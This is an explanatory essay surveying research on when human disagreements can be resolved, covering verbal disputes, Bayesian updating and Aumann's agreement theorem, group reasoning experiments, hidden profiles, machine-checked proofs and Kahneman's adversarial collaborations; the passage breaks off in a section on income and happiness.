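# What research shows about when human disagreements can be resolved

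## What it means to resolve a disagreement

People disagree about what words mean, about facts, about how far to trust a source, about the future and about what matters. Researchers in psychology, economics, political science and philosophy have studied what happens when the parties exchange arguments or look at evidence together. Sometimes the parties come to agree, often they do not, and occasionally they end up further apart. Courts, scientific journals and expert panels rely on argument to settle disputes. Several proposals for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on argument, since people would judge a system's work by the reasons it produces.

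Much of this research builds on two results from the 1970s that people often overstate. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot hold different opinions once those opinions are common knowledge among them. In 1979, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder, and both groups reported becoming surer of what they already thought.

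### Agreement, good reasons and accuracy

A couple might disagree about whether the last train home leaves at 23:10 or 23:40. If one of them gets tired of arguing and says "fine, 23:40", their stated views match, and a survey before and after would record a success, although neither has given the other a reason. If they instead find a timetable in a drawer, they might agree because they both accept it as evidence, but still miss the train because the timetable is last year's.

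A disagreement is resolved when the parties come to hold the same view because of reasons or evidence they both accept, and not through pressure, fatigue or compromise. Convergence is any measured narrowing of the gap between views, whatever its cause. Members of a group can converge by yielding to the majority, so a smaller spread of opinion is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded by an argument.

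Accuracy is a separate matter, because it can rise while the parties still disagree. If a claim is true, and one person's confidence in it rises from 90% to 99% while another's rises from 10% to 50%, both have become more accurate but they are still 49 points apart. To measure accuracy, a researcher needs to get the right answer from outside the discussion, and nobody has that answer in many of the disputes people care about most.

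### Five kinds of disagreement

How much argument can do depends a good deal on what the parties disagree about.

- Words. A seller advertises a flat with three bedrooms and a buyer counts two. They agree about the third room's size and its sloping ceiling, and differ over whether to call it a bedroom.
- Checkable facts. Two colleagues disagree about whether the pharmacy closes at six. One of them rings the pharmacy.
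- The weight of evidence. Two parents read the same forty glowing reviews of a nursery. One sees forty satisfied families; the other suspects that the owner's friends wrote them.
- Long-range forecasts. Two brothers disagree about whether their town will have more people in 2060 than it has now. They have plenty to argue from, but the answer will come too late to correct either of them.
- Values. Two sisters agree on what a carer costs and on how their father would fare with and without one. They still disagree about whether his wish to stay at home outweighs the strain on the family.

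Most real disputes combine different kinds of disagreement. An argument about the death penalty usually involves a factual question about deterrence, some mistrust of the other side's studies, and a question about whether the state may kill at all. Evidence on deterrence may answer the factual question without settling the policy dispute. The political scientist Alexander Coppock gave another example in the Yale Alumni Magazine. If people are shown that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate, both supporters and opponents of the policy may come to favour it more but still disagree with each other.

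### Disputes about words

A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. William James, the American philosopher, said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being behind it at some point. Once the parties distinguish these senses, their disagreement disappears. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, treats this disappearance as a central mark of a verbal dispute, roughly one that arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

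People are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that does not depend on definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would at least partly settle the original dispute. Such a sentence is close to what some researchers call a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main one. If the parties find such a sentence, their dispute was not wholly about the word, and they now have a clearer statement of it. If they find none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

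Chalmers gives two examples of banning a disputed word from an argument. The first is about whether O.J. Simpson, the former American football player whom a jury acquitted in 1995, is a murderer. Without the word "murderer," the parties can still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. The second is about whether Pluto is a planet. Two people who agree on its size and orbit may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet," except perhaps whether astronomers should respect tradition in how they use it.

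The test has a quicker version for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can label these freedom-1 and freedom-2, stop using the word "freedom" on its own, and see whether they still disagree, for instance about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2. Some pairs of philosophers will and others will not, so a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair and real for another. Many disputes are partly verbal, involving disagreement about both meaning and fact.

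A verbal dispute can still matter, because whether an act counts as "torture", or a union as "marriage", affects how the law treats it and how people feel about it. The test of banning the disputed word also has an exception. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and arise only for especially basic concepts. Still, if two people cannot restate a moral dispute in other terms, that does not show it was about words.

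### When shared evidence narrows a gap

For questions of fact there is a standard account of how a person should revise a belief, Bayes's rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. Start with the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

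Suppose Ann is 90% confident of a claim (odds of 9 to 1) and Ben is 10% confident (odds of 1 to 9). They read a report and agree that its findings are nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds become 81 to 1, or about 99%, and Ben's become 9 to 9, or 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 49. A second, independent report of the same strength would take Ann to 99.9% and Ben to 90%. Neither has changed their method, and Ann's odds are still 81 times Ben's at every stage. The percentages get closer only because Ann's is already near 100% and can barely rise.

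Shared evidence reliably narrows a disagreement only when people agree on what it shows. Suppose Ann and Ben both think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and then read the same report. Ann thinks the report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she ends at 75%. Ben thinks it is three times as likely if the claim is false, perhaps because he distrusts whoever paid for it, so he ends at 25%. The report has moved them 50 points apart, though neither made an arithmetic mistake.

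People can agree about what a piece of evidence shows and still disagree more after seeing it, at least in the short run. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two doctors who see the same test result and each become surer of a different diagnosis. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one doctor gives disease A a probability of 60%, B 10% and C 30%, while the other gives A 10%, B 60% and C 30%. Both agree that a test rules out C and has no bearing on the choice between A and B. Each doctor then divides C's 30% between A and B in proportion to their earlier probabilities, and goes from 60% to about 86% on the disease they already favoured.

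More evidence will broadly bring such people together eventually if they agree on how probable each observation is under each possibility, and nobody has ruled out the truth in advance. That agreement has to be very close, because in earlier models reviewed in *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), even a vanishingly small uncertainty about those probabilities leaves substantial disagreement, however much evidence accumulates. *Change My View?*, a 2026 paper on online persuasion, describes a related model by Freeborn in which people hold background beliefs about which sources are reliable, and more data can entrench the dispute. The paper suggests seeking agreement on those background beliefs, which in practice would mean arguing about the sources before the claim.

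### Aumann's theorem and its premises

Aumann considered people who share only their conclusions, not their evidence. His theorem has two stated premises. The first is that the parties have common priors, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. The second is that their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If both premises hold, the estimates must be equal.

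For example, suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. If they tell each other only these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each might have tossed more than once, a single exchange may not be enough, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3 and the listener can't tell how many tosses the number is based on. They then revise their numbers and share them again, and Aumann's result implies that they will keep doing this until the numbers match.

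The proof starts with all the situations compatible with the two people's common knowledge. The first person's estimate would be the same whatever she had learned within that set, so it equals her average probability over the whole set. The same holds for the second person. Because they share a prior, this average is the same for both, so their estimates are equal. The shared estimate can still be wrong, since two people who have both seen misleading tosses will agree on a misleading number.

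Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate, as another of Aumann's examples shows. There are four equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 4, and a claim is true in 1 and 4. The actual situation is 1. Ann learns only that it is 1 or 2, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Ben learns only that it is not 4, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but they still differ because Ben cannot rule out situation 3, where Ann would know only that it was 3 or 4 and so would be unsure of his number. They will agree if they announce their numbers in turn. When Ben says 1/3, Ann learns nothing new about the claim, but it becomes public that situation 4 is ruled out. In situation 3, Ann would now say 0. She still says 1/2, so Ben rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

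Real people certainly lack one of these premises, perfect common knowledge, but that is probably not why they disagree. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves that when common knowledge holds only approximately, the remaining disagreement has an upper limit that depends on how far common knowledge falls short, so people who come close to common knowledge of each other's views should nearly agree.

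Common priors are the more doubtful premise. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that weakening most of Aumann's other assumptions changes his result little, but that the result depends on this one. In their view, people disagree because each starts out assuming that he or she reasons better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) replaces the common prior with a seemingly weaker condition, that people who have the same information hold the same probabilities. Ann and Ben, who interpret the same report differently, violate that condition too.

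But even common priors would not guarantee agreement. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that the proof relies on assumptions its usual statement omits, including common knowledge of which prior people share and common knowledge that they all update by Bayes's rule. If either assumption is weakened, people with the same prior can openly disagree. Lederman's examples are scientists who have read each other's work for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial. It seems more plausible that each of them has some doubts about how the others reason than that they are all irrational.

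In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) put 48 students in groups of six and had them bet on whether two hidden features of an urn matched. Each student saw one private draw, which indicated the first feature correctly three times in four, and then the whole group saw 14 public draws. When all the public draws concerned the second feature, students came to agree about that feature but disagreed more about the bet, because they combined it with different private draws about the first. In theory, such public draws move two people whose private draws conflict from both giving a match a 50% chance towards giving it 75% and 25%.

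The researchers then showed everyone the whole group's total bets, which gave the students enough information to agree. Because the experiment had given them common priors, the theorem implied that they should agree, but disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 sets of bets. Students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's, although the majority of bets had picked the right answer in 21 of the 24 sets. This was partly reasonable, since about one in five students had favoured a side in the first round, when no one had any useful information. The result shows that people can lack confidence in each other's reasoning even when they share everything else the theorem requires. It does not show how a conversation would have gone, because the bets were anonymous and for small sums, and students had no chance to explain them.

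### Control groups, regression to the mean and preregistration

The 1979 death penalty experiment seemed to show that evidence itself pushes opponents further apart, which would be a worse problem than mistrust and hard to reconcile with ordinary updating. In the model from *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a mixed pair of findings can strengthen opposite beliefs only if people's prior beliefs affect how they interpret each finding.

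Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. All 48 read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that found none, with criticisms of both. Asked how their attitudes had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern, with larger shifts. They concluded that the original finding was repeatable but that Lord, Ross and Lepper had misinterpreted it.

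The 1979 design lacked a control group, a comparable set of people, ideally chosen at random, who do not get the treatment. Every student read the mixed evidence, so nobody knows what they would have reported had they read nothing, or only one of the studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Both sides still rated the study that supported their view as better done and more convincing, so people can learn from a study even if they have a low opinion of it. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) reports the same pattern across many randomised experiments on political questions. Opposed groups move in the same direction by about the same small amount, so the distance between them stays roughly the same.

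A control group also lets researchers correct for regression to the mean. Any single measurement is partly chance, so people selected for extreme answers will on average give less extreme ones next time, even if nothing has changed their views. A student whose settled view is a 6 out of 10 might answer 9 after an irritating morning, get into the study because of it, and answer 6 the following week. If researchers select the most extreme people on both sides of a question, the two sides will seem to have moved closer together when they are asked again. An untreated group selected in the same way should drift by the same amount, so researchers can subtract that drift.

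Preregistration limits the choices researchers can make after seeing their results. Before collecting data, they file a dated public plan that states the hypothesis, the measure and the analysis. The death penalty experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. Among people who read the mixed evidence, Guess and Coppock got different results depending on whether they asked people how far they thought their attitudes had moved or compared those attitudes before and after. They report that no replication using the before-and-after measure had found the two sides moving apart. A researcher who could choose the measure afterward could report whichever result looked better. Preregistration removes that freedom, but it does not fix a weak design. The experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper would still have lacked a control group even if they had registered every detail.

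## Problems whose answers can be checked

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty could not look up the right answer. Psychologists who study how groups reason often use puzzles instead, because the experimenter knows the answer and anyone who finds it can show the others why it is right. On many of these puzzles, people who argue with each other do far better than people who think alone.

### The Wason selection task

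The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known of these puzzles in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 can't break the rule whatever is behind it, and neither can the K, because the rule doesn't apply to consonants. Most people pick the A alone, or the A and the 4, and miss the 7.

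In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to students working alone or in small groups. About 9% of the students who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. The groups can't simply have adopted their most popular answer, because so few people solved the task alone that the most popular answer would nearly always have been wrong.

Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to estimate how well individuals and groups do on the task. Every sample underestimated the benefit of discussion, even after solving the problem in a group themselves.

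### One right answer against a majority

Groups might succeed because someone with a good argument persuades the rest, or because people who are right sound surer of themselves. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these two explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). One of their experiments used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married.

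Swiss students answered alone, rated their confidence, and then discussed the puzzle in groups of three to five until they agreed. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% after discussion. Eleven groups had at least one member who began with the right answer, and all eleven adopted it. In five of them, a single student persuaded companions who all had the same wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

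The researchers left out one group that had a correct member and still gave the standard wrong answer, so the record is slightly less perfect than it looks. Its members had followed the logic but objected that a widower, for example, might count as neither married nor unmarried, which is a dispute about what a word means. Afterwards, 39% of students could apply what they had learned to solve two new puzzles alone. "Yes" was the wrong answer to one of these, so they can't just have memorised the group's conclusion.

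In other experiments, the researchers removed tone of voice and group pressure by showing people a short printed argument, from an earlier participant, against the answer they had just chosen. On three arithmetic puzzles, people switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 18 of 40 cases, and from the right answer to a wrong one in none of 35. On the puzzle about Linda, people who had been very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to switch as those who had been less sure. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded only one person in 26, so people were responding to the argument's logic and not just its wording.

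Large groups show a similar pattern. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

But groups sometimes follow a confident member who is wrong. Trouche and colleagues also tested French ten-year-olds, and on two arithmetic problems 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted that member's answer. On a third problem, only 8 of 13 did, and the most confident children often persuaded their group even when they were wrong. The researchers adapted that problem from an old puzzle about a trader who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. The trader makes $20, but many people say $10 because they subtract a $10 loss for buying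 the horse back at a higher price. The right argument requires only addition and subtraction, so the children could presumably follow it. The researchers suggest that some found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

Earlier experiments had found that confidence also affects which answer people adopt. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. In twelve pairs, the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted that member's answer. Multiple-choice questions may partly explain such results, because someone who guesses correctly has no argument to offer.

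### When the truth wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades asking which problems allow a correct minority to prevail. In a 1986 paper, Laughlin and Alan Ellis said that an answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold:

- The group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or the meanings of words in a language.
- The group has enough information to find the answer within that system.
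- Members who are wrong understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin and Ellis found that on mathematical problems that met these conditions, one correct member was usually enough for the group to reach the right answer, which psychologists call "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, a correct member more often needs a second person's support, because someone who happens to know a capital city can't derive it for the others. On matters of judgment, such as which design is more attractive or whether a defendant seems guilty, groups mostly adopt the view that most members held at the start, so they may reach agreement without resolving the disagreement.

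Most of the conditions concern the people as much as the problem, so an answer can be demonstrable to one group and not to another. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed. The children had probably never met that distinction, and the best arguments available to them favoured the wrong answer. Adults have similar trouble with base-rate problems, which require combining a piece of evidence with how common something is to begin with. For some of these problems, arguments for the textbook answer persuade no more people than arguments against it, and experts have long disagreed about the answers.

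### Why people judge other people's arguments better than their own

Most people can't solve the card problem alone, but they can recognise a good solution when they hear one. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain this with their argumentative theory of reasoning. They propose that reasoning evolved to persuade others and to decide when to let others persuade us. Someone who wants to persuade looks for reasons on one side and can stop at the first that seems good enough, because the listener will object if it is weak. The listener has to be more careful, since accepting a bad argument could do harm and rejecting a good one means losing useful information. Mercier therefore expects better results when opinions conflict, because people then put more of their effort into evaluating arguments. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber say that even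 in successful groups people produce reasons in a "biased and lazy" way, and that the groups do well because members judge each other's reasons more strictly.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) had people write arguments for their answers to logic problems and then assess arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer.

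*Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and people learned as much from the auctions. The researchers attribute this to the pooling of information and to payoffs that showed people how they were doing. So people can find the right answer without trying to help or persuade each other, at least if they get feedback when they are wrong. The groups that Claidière and colleagues studied had no such feedback when they could see only each other's answers, which may be why the right answer spread so little.

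People are also biased when they judge arguments on subjects they care about. In the death penalty experiments, both sides rated the study they agreed with as better done. Trouche and colleagues suggest that their argument was simple enough for some people to see the point at once, before they started looking for objections. If so, the result may not carry over to longer arguments, which give people more time to find objections.

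The claim about evolution is harder to test. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes sees deductive reasoning as a set of practices that people developed and learned from each other. Her account also gives dialogue a central role, so the success of groups on the card problem fits both views. Moshman, whose experiment with Geil is among the best evidence that discussion helps, later wrote that groups can be less rational than their members, depending on their size and circumstances. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help when members share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about what it is.

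### Evidence that nobody mentions

Everyone who tries the card problem sees all four cards. In many real decisions, though, each person knows something the others don't, and the group can consider only what somebody mentions.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Ruth has six strengths and Tom has four, all equally important. All three people know Tom's four strengths, but each knows only two of Ruth's, and no two know the same ones. Each therefore prefers Tom, four to two, although together they have the evidence that Ruth is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 with groups of four students choosing among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information in a way that hid that candidate's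 advantage, fewer than a quarter did.

Probability explains part of the failure. If each of the three people has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 40% chance of coming up. A fact they all know comes up unless all three fail to mention it, so its chance is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. They will therefore probably hear more about Tom, and may take the repetition as a sign that he is the stronger candidate.

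*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information only one member had, by about two standard deviations. When the information needed to identify the best option was split among members, which is called a hidden profile, groups were about eight times less likely to find that option than groups whose members all had full information.

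Sharing all the facts doesn't fully solve the problem. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals part of the information, let them form a preference and then gave them the rest. Many kept their first choice, partly because they rated facts that supported it more highly. Disagreement helps, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members began with different favourites solved more hidden profiles, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate.

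Groups also do better when they believe there is an answer to find. Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups a murder mystery and divided the clues among the members. The researchers told some groups that they had enough clues to identify the culprit, and told others that they might not have enough and should judge who was most likely guilty. All the groups had the same clues, but those told they had enough discussed the critical clues more and named the right suspect more often.

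### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the extreme case of a field whose answers can be demonstrated. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof, and when a proof is valid, people can't reach different conclusions by weighing the evidence differently. But a proof can run to hundreds of pages that few people can read, so most mathematicians rely on a few specialists' word that it is correct.

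A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of that need for trust. Someone writes the claim and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Anyone can rerun the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that readers no longer have to trust the company about the mathematics behind its result on the equations of fluid flow.

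In October 2026 a machine-checked proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts believed. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Foundational Assumption of Computer Science* (Xu Yue, 2026, in Chinese) explains with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in the position named. The question is whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but according to the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. If δ were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double that minimum. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and other researchers assumed it in order to show that many other problems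 are hard.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean. The new method's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, and related posts. This contradicts the hypothesis because the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. They worked without pay. Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof completely unreadable, and the team wrote a clearer one before the release. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, also formalised in Lean. By 1 November a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) was assuming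 that both companies' proofs were correct.

A computer can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked this by hand and found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation therefore settles the theoretical question but has no effect on solving actual puzzles.

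Hardly anyone was arguing that the hypothesis was false, so it is a better example of experts giving up a shared belief than of opponents coming to agree. The Unique Games Conjecture did have opponents. It says, roughly, that for certain systems of equations, values exist that satisfy 99% of the equations, but it is infeasible to find values that satisfy even 1%. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and never doubted it, though many colleagues did. OpenAI released a proof in early October with a Lean certificate, and Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human yet understood it. Within weeks, Moshkovitz had studied the proof with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and was giving talks to explain it.

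So for a while, experts had strong evidence that the conjecture was true but couldn't follow the reasons. Such evidence is enough to resolve a disagreement about whether a theorem is true, provided both sides trust the checker. But unlike the Swiss students' discussions, it doesn't give them an argument they can use on the next problem.

A Lean check also doesn't settle questions outside the formal statement. Scientific American wrote that such a check "all but guarantees" that OpenAI's result on fluid flow is correct. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denies this.

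### The abc conjecture

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows what can happen without a machine-checked proof. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor, and compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 11, 3 and 5, and their product is 330, much larger than 15. Occasionally c is larger, as in 5 + 27 = 32, where the product is only 30. The conjecture says that if the product is raised to any fixed power above 1, c exceeds the result for only finitely many sums.

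In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, using a theory he built largely alone. Few mathematicians could follow them. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, specialists in related fields, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They left convinced that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating objects that it must keep distinct as if they were identical. In 2021 a journal that Mochizuki edited published the papers after other editors had handled them, but publication changed few minds.

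These able mathematicians shared a standard of proof, had located the exact step in dispute and talked about it for days. But in Laughlin's terms, they disagreed about whether the critics understood the theory well enough to recognise a correct argument. Mochizuki thought they did not, while Scholze and Stix thought there was no correct argument to recognise. More explanation can't easily settle that, because each side can take the other's continued disagreement as a sign of confusion.

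A proof assistant such as Lean could help, because its check of the proof would not depend on whether either side had understood the other. Mochizuki came to favour this approach, and in 2025 he argued for formalizing his theory in Lean. The two sides were then still as divided as in 2018. A complete formal proof would leave Scholze and Stix little to dispute beyond whether the conjecture had been stated correctly, and it takes only a few lines to state. A failed attempt would be less decisive, because Mochizuki's supporters could say that the people writing the Lean version had misunderstood the theory too.

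## Rival scientists who design a study together

Unlike Mochizuki and his critics, scientists who disagree about something observable can run experiments, but each side usually runs its own. One team publishes a finding, another publishes a critique, and the first team replies. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, called this "angry science" in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. He complained that critics tend to attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side's position, and that hardly anyone concedes anything.

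An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together, usually with a neutral arbiter. Kahneman named the method but did not invent it. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about how much it matters whether people take part in setting their own goals, and in 1988 they published joint experiments with Edwin Locke. In a 2001 *Erratum*, Kahneman and his co-authors apologised for overlooking this work.

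### Why a fair test stops looking fair

Kahneman's first attempt was with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about forty years before the lecture. They were studying a visual effect together and disagreed about attention's role in it. Kahneman proposed to settle the disagreement by experiment before a conference that November. He would design a study whose result he thought her theory could not explain, and she would agree beforehand that this result would contradict her theory.

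Several times, the results came out as he had predicted, and within minutes Treisman explained why they were entirely compatible with her view. Eventually she lost patience and designed a test of his theory. He accepted the test, but when the result supported her view, he found a reason to reject it. They gave their talks in November without settling the question and published the experiments eight years later.

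Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain away an unwelcome result. Before an experiment, scientists reason forwards from their theory to what it predicts. To see how the theory could survive an unwelcome result, they would need an extra assumption that is hard to think of in a good test, so they accept for the time being that such a result would count against the theory. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to a slightly altered theory, which is much easier. They think their only mistake was to expect the experiment to prove anything, so they don't feel that they are refusing to admit an error.

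Suppose a woman is sure that coffee after dinner keeps her awake, and lets her husband secretly replace it with decaf on some nights. She sleeps just as badly on those nights. It then occurs to her that the taste alone may keep her awake. She might be right. The experiment they agreed on can't rule that out, so they would need another one.

### The protocol

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol that allows for this. Ralph Hertwig was Kahneman's opponent, and Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. In outline, it works like this:

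1. The opponents agree on the details of a first study. They look for results that would change their minds, at least to some extent.
2. Each opponent says in advance how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter writes this down, because people may later disagree about what they said.
3. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Once the results are in, each side may propose one more experiment.
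4. The arbiter controls the data and rules on disagreements about the design. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.
5. The opponents publish a single paper. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter holds them to a length fixed beforehand.
6. Everyone works to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

The third rule addresses Kahneman's experience with Treisman. An opponent who thinks of a new explanation can test it, but can't simply announce it as a reason to ignore the result. Each side gets only one such test, so the project ends.

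The dispute behind the protocol concerned a different Linda from the one in the puzzle about married people. This Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and she studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

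Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error. When researchers ask how many women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some people may count everyone who is either, just as "friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in both groups. In his own experiment, students who read that wording gave an average answer of 337 in 1,000. Other students, who read "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", gave an average of 125. That was slightly below the 132 that a third group gave for bank tellers, so the error had disappeared with the second wording.

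Kahneman thought that "who are" gave people a strong hint. Hertwig then suggested the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted that it would also remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

In the first joint experiment, people who read Hertwig's new phrase put the number of feminist bank tellers at about 40 in 100, while others put the number of bank tellers at 25. The error therefore occurred with that phrase, as Kahneman had predicted. It also occurred with "who are", which both men had expected to remove it, but it did not occur at all with a second character, James.

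Each opponent then ran his extra experiment. Hertwig dropped a filler question about another occupation because he thought it had affected the answers. The error disappeared, with averages of 22 for his phrase and 21 for bank tellers. Kahneman thought people reason more analytically about a single item than about several, so he added five fillers and asked people to rank all the categories first. The error came back, with averages of 23 for Hertwig's phrase and 14 for bank tellers.

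So each man got the result he wanted from the experiment he had proposed. They stopped there, as agreed, but still disagreed about what the results meant. They had learned that the error depends on what else people are judging at the time, which would have been hard to see from either man's experiment alone. Other researchers repeated the study in 2021. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists their result as mixed. The researchers found the error with Linda but not with James, and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explains the error.

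### Income and happiness

Another of Kahneman's disputes ended much better. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found no such limit. Happiness rose in line with the logarithm of income, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 came with about the same gain as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

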